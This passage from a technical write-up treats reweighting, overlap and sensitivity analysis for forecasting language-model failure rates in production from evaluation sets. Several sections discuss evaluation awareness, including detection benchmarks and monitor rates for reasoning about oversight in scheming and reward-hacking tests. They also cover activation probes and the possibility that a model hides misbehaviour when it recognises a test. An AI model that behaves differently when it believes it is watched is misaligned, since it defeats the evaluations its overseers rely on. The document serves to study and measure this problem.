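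This exponent is half the one in the effective share, so the two calculations measure different things. The figure of 12 is also only a threshold on a logarithmic scale, and the theorem requires a margin that depends on how much the log weights vary. With 20 features, their standard deviation is 2.24, so a margin of two standard deviations raises the requirement from 12 to about 1,100.

The effective share is calculated from the variance of the weights, which can greatly overstate the number of prompts needed. In one example, Chatterjee and Diaconis reweight sets of 100 fair coin tosses to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formulas give a threshold of about 3,700 sets, whereas a calculation from the variance gives 2.8 million. Extremely rare sets with huge weights dominate the variance, but a typical estimate is close to the truth without them.

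Estimating the variance from the sample itself can instead make the estimate look more accurate than it is. In the same example, the estimated standard error stayed fairly small at every sample size up to a million, even at sizes where the estimate was still badly wrong. The standard error can't reflect heavily weighted cases that the sample missed. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check is unreliable in general for the estimator that divides by n. They suspect that self-normalised versions have the same flaw but have not proved it.

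Rare failures need a separate calculation, because an error of one percentage point is small for a failure rate of 50% and useless for a rate of 1%. To get the ratio of the estimate to the true rate close to 1, the relevant divergence compares only the failing production cases with the evaluation set. If prompts with the same covariates fail equally often in both sets, the threshold becomes

(1 / R₁) × exp(average log weight among production failures).

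In the three-type worked example, with the forecast of 1.54% as R₁, the threshold is 65 × 1.8, or about 116 prompts. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) states the condition as a sample much larger than the threshold. The example's 1,000 prompts are about nine times the threshold, a thin margin when a single everyday failure supplies half of the estimate. With 20 normal features and a 1% failure rate unrelated to any of them, the threshold is about 1,200 prompts.

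Evaluators who collect prompts that cause failures can lower this number, but only if those failures resemble the ones in production. Adding 1,000 elaborate jailbreaks does little to improve an estimate that depends on ordinary users' questions.

### More features, less overlap

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines strict overlap, which requires every propensity score to lie between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero. Ordinary overlap lets scores come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. Many modern estimators, including doubly robust ones, need strict overlap for their general guarantees. When the average is over production requests, only the upper limit matters, because evaluation prompts with no production counterpart get weights near zero.

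Their main result limits how far apart the two sets can be. With d uncorrelated covariates of variance 1 and equal numbers of prompts from each source, strict overlap implies that the average difference in means is at most

√((1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / d).

For η = 0.1, the limit on the average difference is about 0.60 standard deviations with 20 covariates and 0.084 with 1,000. An embedding with 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates could therefore meet the condition only if its coordinates were, on average, nearly balanced before any adjustment. Correlation between coordinates loosens the limit, and if a few underlying factors account for most of the variation, the average difference need not shrink as coordinates are added.

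Reweighting can still be useful when strict overlap fails. If the covariates are normally distributed, any difference in means violates strict overlap, because the weights have no upper limit. The single-feature case in the table therefore violates it but still keeps 78% of the sample.

The same paper offers a more practical test, based on how accurately a classifier can tell evaluation prompts from production prompts. Under strict overlap, no classifier's accuracy can exceed 1 − η, so if one reaches 98% on new prompts, η can be at most 0.02.

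These results leave the analyst with a trade-off between reducing hidden confounding and preserving overlap. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that additional covariates usually make it more plausible that there is no hidden confounding, but make overlap less plausible because it becomes easier to predict which set a prompt came from. An analyst who matches only on topic and length will find plenty of matches but leave difficulty, tone and format unmeasured. Matching on everything in the text captures much more of these differences, but few prompts from one set may then have a counterpart in the other.

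Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study the extreme case, in which the text reveals the group. They ask, for example, whether a polite complaint gets a faster reply. Anyone who reads the complaint can tell whether it is polite, so the propensity score given the full text is always 0 or 1. The same difficulty arises when a prompt's wording reveals that it comes from a test.

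One solution replaces each text with two numbers, a language model's predictions of the outcome in each group. For prompts, these would be estimates of r₀(x) and r₁(x), the failure rates in evaluation and production. The two numbers should keep whatever affects failure and drop details that only reveal whether a prompt came from evaluation or production. An analyst can then estimate propensity scores from them and use a doubly robust estimator.

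Gui and Veitch tested this on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes, where the true effect was 0 or 1. Across eight settings, their method's average absolute bias ranged from 0.002 to 0.114. A method that used only the outcome predictions had a bias of 0.076 to 0.563, although it did better in one setting. Their method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 57 to 87% of the time, compared with 0 to 2% for the other method, but they should have contained it about 95% of the time.

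Applying the method to prompts would require failure data from both evaluation and production, so a company could not use it in this form before release. The method also depends on the model of r₀(x) not relying on details that only reveal a prompt's source. That model is fitted to evaluation prompts alone and must then predict failures on production prompts that look nothing like tests. The method does not help when a feature such as exam format both reveals the source and makes the task harder, because the two numbers would still reflect the format's effect on difficulty and overlap could still fail.

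### Signs of poor overlap in real evaluations

The detection experiment by Williams and colleagues suggests that the problem is severe for conventional test suites. Their GPT-5.2 detector classified all but about 10 of roughly 16,000 evaluation records as tests. Its lowest detection rate was 98.9%, on OpenAI-Proof QA, a private question-answering set where it classified about 4 of the 360 records as production.

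Suppose we reweight the evaluation set using only the detector's label as a covariate. Records labelled "production" make up 1.1% of OpenAI-Proof QA and 94.6% of traffic, so each such record in the evaluation set would get a weight of 85, while the other 356 would get a weight of 0.05 each. The effective sample size would be about 4.5, before any adjustment for topic, length or other covariates.

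This calculation is only an illustration, because the detector read complete records, including the model's responses and any tool use, and the prompts alone might be harder to classify. The detector also gave labels, not calibrated probabilities, so we can't tell from them how close the propensity scores are to 0 or 1. The two sets could also be easier to tell apart than the labels suggest, since nobody had trained the detector on examples from them. Restating the prompts as plain task descriptions might restore some overlap by hiding their format.

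Williams and colleagues report that most of the production conversations the detector classified as tests seemed to involve people informally trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments. Traditional evaluations may represent this small part of the traffic reasonably well, but an analyst who insists on close matches could end up with an estimate that applies mainly to these kinds of conversations.

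### Answering for part of the traffic

Trimming discards prompts whose propensity scores are too close to 0 or 1. A widely used rule of thumb, proposed by Crump and colleagues in 2009, keeps prompts with scores between 0.1 and 0.9. In the normal example, with equal numbers of prompts from each source, this rule keeps 91% of the pool with 5 features, 43% with 20 and 2% with 100.

D'Amour and colleagues show that the share of prompts kept by trimming can't exceed the best classifier's error rate divided by η. If a classifier is right 98% of the time, the 0.1 to 0.9 rule (η = 0.1) can keep at most a fifth of the pool. The first prompts removed are the production prompts least like any test, which may be the ones the evaluator is worried about.

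Trimming also changes the population of prompts that the estimate describes. The trimmed estimate equals the original average effect only under an extra assumption, such as that context has the same effect on every type of prompt. But in the worked example, the gap in failure rates ranges from 0 to 2 points across prompt types.

The number of production prompts in the pool can also change the result, because the propensity score depends on the sizes of the two samples. With 1,000 prompts from each source, the rule drops the adversarial prompts, which have a score of 0.03, and the remaining gap is 0.41 points. With 2,000 production prompts, the score of everyday requests rises from 0.89 to 0.94, so the rule drops them too, leaving only sensitive requests and a gap of zero. An analyst can avoid this by setting the limit on the importance weight, which doesn't depend on sample sizes. If the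 target is production, the analyst also doesn't need to discard prompts with low scores.

Overlap weights, which Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky proposed in 2018, replace the cut-off with a gradual reduction in weight. Each prompt's weight is the probability that a prompt with its covariates comes from the other source, so evaluation prompts get e(x) and production prompts get 1 − e(x). No weight can exceed 1, and kinds of prompt found almost entirely in one set contribute very little to the comparison.

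With equal sample sizes, overlap weights produce the shared population that Cai and colleagues prefer, and the gap is 0.41 points. If the analyst adds traffic until production prompts outnumber evaluation prompts by 100 to 1, the population moves towards the evaluation set's mix and the gap rises to 1.33 points, even though the model's behaviour is the same. An analyst who uses overlap weights should therefore fix the ratio of the two samples in advance and describe the resulting population.

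Both methods suit someone who wants to know whether context changes behaviour at all, because an effect on comparable prompts is enough to show that it does. They are less useful to a company that needs the failure rate for all its traffic. The company would also have to report how much traffic the estimate leaves out and explain what it expects to happen in that traffic.

### Keeping all of production in the answer

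Clipping sets a maximum weight and reduces every larger weight to it. If we cap the weights in the worked example at 4, everyday prompts count half as much as they should. The effective sample size rises from 152 to 204 and the standard error falls from 0.83 to 0.76 points, but the estimate rises from 1.54% to 1.90%. The typical total error, which combines bias and random error, is 0.84 points, slightly larger than without clipping.

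A different cap might work better, but to choose it well the analyst needs some idea of the bias, which depends on failure rates on the scarce prompts. Clipping also changes the population less openly than trimming does, because the analyst still calls the result an estimate for production even though everyday requests make up 67% of the weighted set, compared with 80% of real traffic.

An outcome model can predict failure rates for kinds of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014) distinguishes interpolation, which estimates an outcome from within the range of the observed data, from extrapolation beyond it. The paper describes a check based on the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the data points. If a production prompt lies outside the hull of the evaluation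 prompts, the outcome model has to extrapolate. With even a moderate number of covariates, many production prompts will lie outside the hull.

Suppose evaluation prompts have between 100 and 1,000 tokens, and the failure rate rises from 1% to 2% over that range. If the rate rises in a straight line, it will reach 12% at 10,000 tokens. If it rises by one percentage point with each tenfold increase in length, it will reach only 3%. When failures are this rare, we could hardly tell from a few thousand evaluation prompts which curve fits better, even though their predictions for long conversations differ by a factor of four.

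D'Amour and colleagues note that assumptions about the outcome can make overlap easier to achieve. If the failure rate depends on the covariates only through a simple summary, such as a difficulty score, the evaluation and production prompts need to overlap only on that summary. Researchers could then compare a long production conversation with a short test question of equal difficulty. But they can't use the evaluation data to check this assumption for kinds of prompt the data don't contain.

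Bounds avoid such assumptions by giving the full range of failure rates compatible with the data. Suppose the evaluation set contained no everyday requests, which make up 80% of production. Sensitive and adversarial requests contribute 0.18 × 3 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.74 percentage points to the reweighted failure rate. Everyday requests could fail anywhere between 0% and 100% of the time, so the overall rate would lie between 0.74% and 80.74%.

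The width of these bounds equals the share of traffic that has no counterpart, so they are too wide to be useful for rare failures unless almost all traffic has one. An additional assumption can narrow them. For example, if everyday requests fail no more often than sensitive ones, which fail 3% of the time, the upper bound drops to 3.14%. Readers can judge this assumption much more easily when it is stated separately than when it is built into an outcome model.

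### When the effective sample size looks healthy

The effective sample size doesn't show whether a type of prompt is missing from the evaluation set altogether. Suppose again that the evaluation set has no everyday requests and is 90% sensitive and 10% adversarial. Production contains these two types in the same ratio, so every evaluation prompt gets the same weight. With 1,000 prompts, the effective sample size is the full 1,000, even though 80% of production traffic has no counterpart in the evaluation set.

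Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples. They also give an example in which this check is misleading. One case makes up half of the target population but is extremely rare in the sampling population. A moderately sized sample almost never includes it, so all the observed weights are equal and the check passes.

The average weight before self-normalising is more revealing in both examples. It should be close to 1, but it is 0.2 in the first and usually 0.5 in the second. This check doesn't work with kernel mean matching or KLIEP, because both methods force the average to be about 1 even when the evaluation set lacks some kinds of production prompts.

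Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found a similar failure with real language models, though they weighted responses instead of prompts. They used Llama 3.3 70B's responses to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where people chat with anonymous models, to try to estimate how other configurations would score, including a larger model and the same model with a different system prompt. They weighted each response by the probability that the new configuration would produce it, divided by the probability that the original would.

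For the three configurations that differed substantially from the original, the effective sample size was below 1% of the actual sample. Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, partly by making them rise or fall steadily with an automated judge's score for each response. This raised the effective sample size to between 82% and 95% of the actual sample, but the resulting estimates ranked pairs of configurations correctly only 47% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

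Smoothing makes weights more equal, so it raises the effective sample size without adding any relevant data. Giving every prompt in the worked example a weight of 1 would restore the effective sample size to the full 1,000 but return the estimate to the raw 7.7%. The smoothed estimates of individual scores were fairly accurate, with a typical error of 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1 once the researchers excluded a deliberately unhelpful configuration. Smoothing could produce this accuracy by pulling every estimate towards the original model's average. The estimates would then be close when the configurations had similar scores, but they would be of little use for judging which configuration was better.

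Landesberg and Narayan report standard errors inflated by a factor of 24 to 61, which they attribute to poor coverage. They defined a region containing 90% of each new configuration's typical responses and found that only 19 to 49% of the original responses fell inside it. By their formula, coverage this low would multiply the standard error by only about 1.3 to 2.1, so most of the inflation seems to come from differences within the region.

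The weights were also unreliable. A configuration identical to the original should have had an effective sample size of 100%, but the raw figure was 26%. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of poor coverage and bad probability estimates. It still shows that an effective sample size above 80% doesn't guarantee a useful comparison.

A coverage check should start from production prompts. The analyst can sample them, look for evaluation prompts close to each one, and report the share that have no close match. Reading the unmatched prompts shows what the evaluation set lacks.

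Landesberg and Narayan got better results from new data than from new weights. They ordered 94% of pairs correctly when they generated and scored fresh responses from each configuration. An evaluator can similarly add prompts of the missing kinds. Public chat collections are one source, though Williams and colleagues caution that the usefulness of these collections for agentic work needs separate validation. A developer can also sample prompts from its own traffic with known probabilities, over-sampling the kinds most likely to cause failures while giving every kind of request a real chance of selection.

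## Why does matching leave in place the cues that only the model notices?

New prompts can fill gaps in the measured covariates X, but they don't help with a cue the analyst has not recorded. Two groups of prompts can match exactly on X and still differ in the unmeasured cues U.

Suppose every prompt in both sets asks for the same kind of coding help, in the same language and at the same length, so X is identical throughout. An unrecorded cue, such as a project folder that holds only the files the task needs, appears in 90% of evaluation prompts and 5% of production prompts. In both sets, the model fails on 1% of prompts with the cue and 6% of prompts without it.

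| Source | With the cue | Without the cue | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 90% | 10% | 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 6 = 1.5% |
| Production | 5% | 95% | 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 6 = 5.75% |

Every prompt has the same propensity score, so the analyst can pair any evaluation prompt with any production prompt, and the expected failure rates remain 1.5% and 5.75%. Reweighting doesn't change them either, because every weight is 1. The balance checks all pass, because the standardised mean differences are zero, a classifier trained on X has an AUC of 0.5, and the effective sample size equals the actual one.

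The gap between the two failure rates equals the difference in how common the cue is, multiplied by the difference the cue makes to failure: (0.90 − 0.05) × (6 − 1) = 4.25 percentage points. Matching can shrink the first factor only if X helps predict the cue. Suppose the analyst adds the number of files in the folder to X and finds an evaluation partner for every production prompt. The cue still appears in 5% of the production prompts, but it might appear in only 55% of their partners, because folders with many files are less often tidy. The gap then falls to (0.55 − 0.05) × 5 = 2.5 percentage points. A text embedding may capture some cues this way, but not a cue outside the text, such as a tool that always responds instantly.

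### Part of the test or part of the request

Whether the analyst should want to remove the gap depends on where the cue comes from.

If the tidy folder is part of the test environment, a production request moved there would have a 90% chance of encountering the folder and would fail 1.5% of the time. The average context effect τ is therefore 5.75 − 1.5 = 4.25 percentage points, and the cue is the mechanism by which the test setting changes behaviour. The matched comparison gives the right answer because the analyst left the cue out of X. Comparing only prompts with the same cue status would give a gap of zero and hide the whole effect.

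Now suppose the cue is a feature of the request. For example, evaluators might tend to state tasks completely, while real users leave things out. A complete request may look like a test, but it is also easier because the model has less to guess. Production requests moved into the test would still be incomplete, so the model would fail on 5.75% of them there too. The context effect is therefore zero, the whole 4.25-point difference comes from hidden confounding, and the analyst should adjust for completeness.

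The logged data are identical in the two cases. The cases differ in whether the feature would stay with the request if someone sent the same request through the other channel. Difficulty usually would, and so would a user's sincerity if it shows in the wording. Stakes are harder to classify because they depend partly on the text and partly on the setting. A request about a hospital's dosing schedule describes higher stakes than one about a toy data set, and that description is the same in either channel. But deleting a customer database has real consequences in production and none in a sandbox.

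A feature such as the database name "test_db" can both suggest that the model is in a test and give it good reason to think that deleting the database would do little harm. An analyst must either adjust for the name and remove both influences, or leave it out and keep both.

### Why either kind of cue spoils a forecast

A company that wants to forecast the production failure rate doesn't need to know which role the cue plays. It assumes that prompts with the same X fail equally often in both sets, so it forecasts 1.5% when the true rate is 5.75%.

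If someone discovers the cue and adds it to X, reweighting corrects the forecast in both cases. Evaluation prompts without the cue get a weight of 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, those with it get 0.05 / 0.90 = 0.056, and the weighted rate is 5.75%. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, the effective sample size is about 111. It can therefore be right to include the cue in X when forecasting but leave it out when estimating the context effect.

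This repair requires some evaluation prompts without the cue. If every prompt has it, the observed failure rate is 1% however the prompts are weighted. The evaluation then contains no information about the 95% of production traffic that lacks the cue, so without further assumptions the production failure rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 95.05%. GPT-5.2 recognises conventional test records almost perfectly, which suggests that real test suites may come close to this situation.

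### How well models pick up cues

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) introduced the first dedicated benchmark of models' ability to recognise evaluations, with 1,000 records from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best of nine models reached an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools. Devbunova (2026) notes in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* that people did better overall, at about 0.92.

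Its successor, EvalDetectBench, has 413 test records and 333 records of real use. Scores on it range from 0.76 to 0.89, but they aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.83 because the records are different. Each closed developer's newest model scored highest among that developer's models. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's models, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's.

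In the benchmark, each model answers up to five questions about a record, chosen from a pool of 20 because they best bring out that model's ability. Some ask directly whether the record comes from an evaluation. Others ask whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world, or whether the requester already seems to know what a good answer looks like. The stakes of a request and the sincerity of the requester could affect a model's behaviour even if the model never considered whether it was in a test.

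The answers also show that recognising a test involves more than one judgement. GPT-5.4 judged that nearly all the records from a small version of SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and from GDPval, a set of realistic professional tasks, came from a test. Yet it almost never judged that the purpose was to measure its performance.

Models notice some cues that few analysts would think to record. Li and colleagues found that all their models rated conversations with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like. These conversations averaged 0.41 on a scale where 1 means "test", compared with 0.53 for replies by GPT models and 0.60 for replies by Gemini models. The style of the replies mattered more than the users' tasks, and the differences persisted after the researchers regenerated the last nine messages. An analyst who matched conversations only on what the users wrote would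 miss this cue.

Fortune (2025) describes an even less predictable cue. During a test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that people don't actually change their minds the way the supposed user had, and that it thought it was being tested. Evaluators found similar remarks in about 13% of transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. A list of covariates probably wouldn't include how believably a user changes their mind.

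Asking a model directly gives a rough upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. Li and colleagues treat their scores as such a limit, assuming that the models answer honestly, but nobody has tested that assumption.

### Awareness in a model's written reasoning

Williams and colleagues used automated monitors to check what GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning without being asked. One monitor searched for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts against its developer's or users' intentions. Another searched for metagaming, the reasoning about oversight and grading mentioned earlier.

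| Source of the records | Explicit awareness of an alignment evaluation | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 0% | 0.84% |

Scheming here means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend, and reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. Explicit awareness was about 70 to 1,500 times as common in these two groups of tests as in production. Some of that difference probably comes from composition, since a test for scheming often mentions oversight in its scenario, while a request for a recipe gives the model no reason to think about oversight. The table compares unmatched sets, so its ratios don't measure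 a context effect.

The monitor checked specifically for awareness of alignment evaluations, and Williams and colleagues expected it to find none in the four capability tests, so the zeros for those tests don't mean that GPT-5.2 failed to recognise them. When asked, separate instances of the same model recognised almost all of these records as tests.

Changes in writing style can also alter how often such remarks appear. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that they were about 30% more common in Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview than in its audit of Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise more to additional refusals and a new way of phrasing them than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests.

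Discarding the transcripts that contain such remarks is therefore a weak safeguard. In one audit, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model voiced no awareness of being tested, but cautioned that this was far from enough. A later Anthropic experiment used a tool that translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into readable sentences. Robo Rhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026) reports that these translations showed suspicion of a test in 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and fewer than 1% of real sessions. This suspicion never appeared in the visible reasoning, so discarding transcripts with explicit remarks would not have removed any of it.

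According to Kumari, Anthropic warns in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and accepts that current measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect. The company therefore also wants evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after release.

People disagree about how much this weakens a safety assessment. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's risk report claims that evaluation awareness only partially undermines its alignment assessments. thezvi replies in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the damage would be much greater if the model were dangerously misaligned. The hidden-cue example supports him, because the gap depends on how much the cue changes behaviour, and a model that hid its misbehaviour during tests would change its behaviour a great deal. Anthropic found that awareness appeared to have only modest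 effects on the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.8, which is reassuring about that model but doesn't show that the effects would be modest in a model that hides misbehaviour.

### Matching on the model's own signal

An analyst who can't list the cues may be able to use the model's activations instead. Researchers often train a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier, to predict from activations whether a prompt is a test. The analyst could add the probe's score to X and match each production prompt with an evaluation prompt that has a similar score.

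The difficulty is that this signal arises only after the model has read the prompt, so it may be a consequence of the test setting. In the hidden-cue example, suppose the signal is either on or off and indicates correctly whether the cue is present in some fixed share of prompts. After matching on it, the following gap remains:

| How often the signal is correct | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| 50% (chance) | 4.25 points |
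| 80% | 3.53 points |
| 95% | 1.68 points |
| 100% | 0 |

The correct answer is 4.25 if the cue comes from the test environment and 0 if it is a confounder that belongs to the request. A more accurate probe makes the estimate worse in the first case and better in the second, and the analyst can't tell from the probe which case applies.

Matching on the signal can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose half the requests in each set are odd, and the model fails on 10% of odd requests and 2% of ordinary ones in both settings. The overall failure rate is then 6% in both, and the context has no effect. Suppose also that every evaluation prompt mentions a sandbox, and that the signal switches on in response to either a sandbox or an odd request. The signal is then on for all evaluation prompts, but only for the odd requests in production. The ordinary production requests therefore have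 no match, and matching compares a failure rate of 6% in evaluation with 10% in production, which looks like a context effect of four points.

There is some evidence that context affects behaviour through the signal. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a test-versus-deployment direction while it answered 200 harmful requests. The rate of successful attacks moved by 7.5 percentage points, falling with shifts towards "deployment" and rising with shifts towards "test". Shifts along random directions had no such effect. For this model, matching on the signal would probably remove part of any real context effect.

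### What the probe is measuring

A probe's score also depends on how researchers built the probe. They often average the model's activations over prompts that announce an evaluation, do the same for prompts that suggest ordinary use, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction, and a prompt's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the wording of those prompts matters. He combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, which gave 36 directions per model, and kept the task text identical. He measured how well each direction separated tests from real requests in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation between this separation and the logarithm of model size was +0.94 for one pair of wordings and −0.82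 for another, although both pairs announced the evaluation in the same words. Four models are very few for a correlation, but each wording's trend was similar when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the test items.

Matching uses only one model, so another of Noël's results matters more here. Directions from the same wording but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different wordings had an average similarity of only 0.37. Two analysts who chose different wordings could therefore score the same prompts quite differently and end up with different pairs. Noël concludes only that this method is an unreliable way to measure whether models internally represent being tested, not that they lack such a representation.

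A probe may detect exam format instead. Devbunova trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish standard benchmark questions from real user prompts of similar length. She then had another model rewrite real user prompts as benchmark questions, and the probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten prompts as tests. It labelled none of the conversational prompts from an evaluation dataset as tests. Rewriting user prompts in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout more than to formality. Matching on its score would mostly mean matching on exam format, which has the problems already described.

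Training the probe on all four combinations of format and source reduced the 94.5% error to 7.2%. However, all the conversational test prompts came from one dataset, and the probe's training data included other examples from it, so the probe may have learned to recognise the dataset. Neither version of the probe labelled any prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test.

Nayan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about probes. They had a language model reword a set of test and deployment prompts. When one model was asked which prompts were tests, its accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8% after the rewording, but a probe trained on the original prompts still separated the two kinds with an AUROC of at least 0.98. They infer that the internal representation doesn't depend on format. However, the tests in this set are synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment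 prompts are real user requests. Noël found that surface form alone largely separates the two kinds in the same set, so the probe may have relied on differences that the rewording left in place.

When Nayan and colleagues tried Devbunova's prompts, which separate format from purpose, the models became much worse at identifying tests when asked. The best AUROC among the open models they tested was 0.622, compared with 0.714 on ordinary chat records. They also compared six measures of evaluation awareness and its effects across models, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was significant. A model's ability to identify tests when asked was almost unrelated to how well a probe could detect the distinction from its activations. Matching on one measure therefore gives an analyst little reason to expect the others to balance.

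Probe scores are also nearly unrelated to what models write about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared the two for individual prompts in six open models and found no rank correlation above 0.19 at any layer. The correlations are low partly because such remarks are rare. Even in the model that made them most often, they appeared in only 6.1% of responses, so a probe that ranked all of those responses first would reach only about 0.41. But random directions, which are subject to the same limit, did at least as well as the probe in four of the six models.

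The internal signal is more useful as a check than as a covariate. After matching on X, the analyst can compare the two groups' scores on several probes built from different wordings. A clear and consistent difference shows that the model's activations register something X doesn't capture. Reading the prompts with the most extreme scores may reveal what it is, and the analyst can then ask whether it belongs to the test or the request. Similar scores are much weaker evidence that no cue remains, since Devbunova's original probe gave the same label to real user prompts and conversational prompts from a test.

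## How strong would a hidden cue have to be to explain the result?

Logged data cannot rule out hidden confounding, but an analyst can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how much of it would overturn a finding. Ye and Zhao (2022), in *Lecture 3*, trace the method to the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. Ronald Fisher had suggested that a genetic trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Cornfield and his colleagues replied in 1959 that if such a trait explained all of smokers' ninefold risk, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, a difference few people found believable.

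Any unrecorded cue in a prompt can play the role of Fisher's genetic trait if the aim is to forecast behaviour. If the aim is to estimate the context effect, only an unrecorded feature of the request itself can.

### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, summarise the required strength in one number. If the failure rate in one group is RR times the rate in the other, and RR is above 1, then

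E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the hidden-cue example, the model failed on 5.75% of production prompts and 1.5% of evaluation prompts with identical measured covariates. The ratio of these failure rates is 3.83, so the E-value is 3.83 + √(3.83 × 2.83), or about 7.1. A hidden feature could explain the whole gap if it were 7.1 times as common in production and made failure 7.1 times as likely. It could not explain the whole gap if both associations were weaker than that.

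This figure doesn't account for sampling error, so VanderWeele and Ding recommend also computing an E-value for the confidence limit closer to 1. With 400 prompts in each group, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.58 to 9.3, and the E-value for 1.58 is only 2.5.

One of their examples has almost the same ratio. Formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed infants, which gives an E-value of 7.2, or 3.0 for the confidence limit. They consider this reasonably strong evidence of a causal effect. A much weaker hidden cue could explain the context effect in the three-type worked example. The production rate of 1.98% is 1.29 times the reweighted rate of 1.54%, so the E-value is 1.9.

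A small E-value means that the evidence for an effect is weak, but an effect may still exist, because hidden confounding can also conceal one. Suppose the model fails equally often on matched prompts from evaluation and production, but the evaluation prompts are harder in some unrecorded way. If being in production doubled the failure rate, a hidden feature that was 3.4 times as common in the evaluation prompts and made failure 3.4 times as likely could cancel the doubling exactly.

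### The bounding factor

The E-value sets the two associations equal, but real cues need not be so balanced. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived the more general formula behind it. Let a be how many times as common the riskier version of a feature is in production, and b how many times as likely failure is with that version. The feature can then change the ratio of failure rates by at most

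ab / (a + b − 1).

The formula describes the worst case, in which every production prompt has the riskier version but only a share 1/a of evaluation prompts do. If prompts with the safer version fail at rate r, the production failure rate is br and the evaluation failure rate is br/a + r(1 − 1/a). Dividing the first by the second gives the bounding factor.

In the hidden-cue example, the riskier condition is having no tidy folder. This occurs in 95% of production prompts and 10% of evaluation prompts, so a is 9.5. It raises the failure rate from 1% to 6%, so b is 6. The bounding factor is 57 / 14.5 = 3.93, which is enough to explain the observed ratio of 3.83. A company with no production failures to examine can use the same factor to test its forecast. If it thinks a cue this strong is possible, its forecast of 1.5% is compatible with a production rate of up to 1.5 × 3.93 = 5.9%.

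VanderWeele and Ding note that twofold or threefold associations are not particularly common in biomedical and social research, and that a variable this strongly associated with both the exposure and the outcome is rarer still. People breastfeed or smoke for many reasons, so any single trait is usually only somewhat more common in one group than in the other. Evaluation prompts, however, often come from a handful of scripts and authors, and one script can put the same feature into every prompt it generates. When GPT-5.2 classified complete records, the label "production" was about 85 times as common in real traffic as in OpenAI-Proof QA. Some of the cues behind this difference probably came from the test environment, but features of the requests could also be very unevenly distributed.

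As a grows, the bounding factor approaches b. With a at 85, a feature would need to multiply failures by only 3.97 to explain our ratio of 3.83. An analyst comparing prompts can rarely assume that a is small, so the observed ratio is often a better guide than the E-value. The argument then depends on b. When failures are rare, b can be large without a dramatic change in behaviour. A rise from 1% to 4%, for example, gives a b of 4 but is only three percentage points.

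### Rosenbaum's gamma for matched pairs

For matched pairs, analysts often report Γ (gamma), from a model Paul Rosenbaum proposed in 1987. In this model, two prompts with the same measured covariates can differ in their odds of coming from production by at most a factor of Γ. A value of 1 means there is no hidden confounding.

When the model fails on exactly one prompt in a pair and the context has no effect, the failure is equally likely to be on the production prompt or the evaluation prompt if Γ is 1. With hidden confounding, the probability that it is on the production prompt can be as high as Γ / (1 + Γ), even though the context still has no effect.

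Suppose the model failed only on the production prompt in 23 of 400 pairs (5.75%) and only on the evaluation prompt in 6 (1.5%). The p-value is the probability that at least 23 of these 29 failures would be on the production side if context had no effect.

| Γ | Highest chance that a failure is on the production side | Highest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.10 |
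| 3 | 75% | 0.39 |

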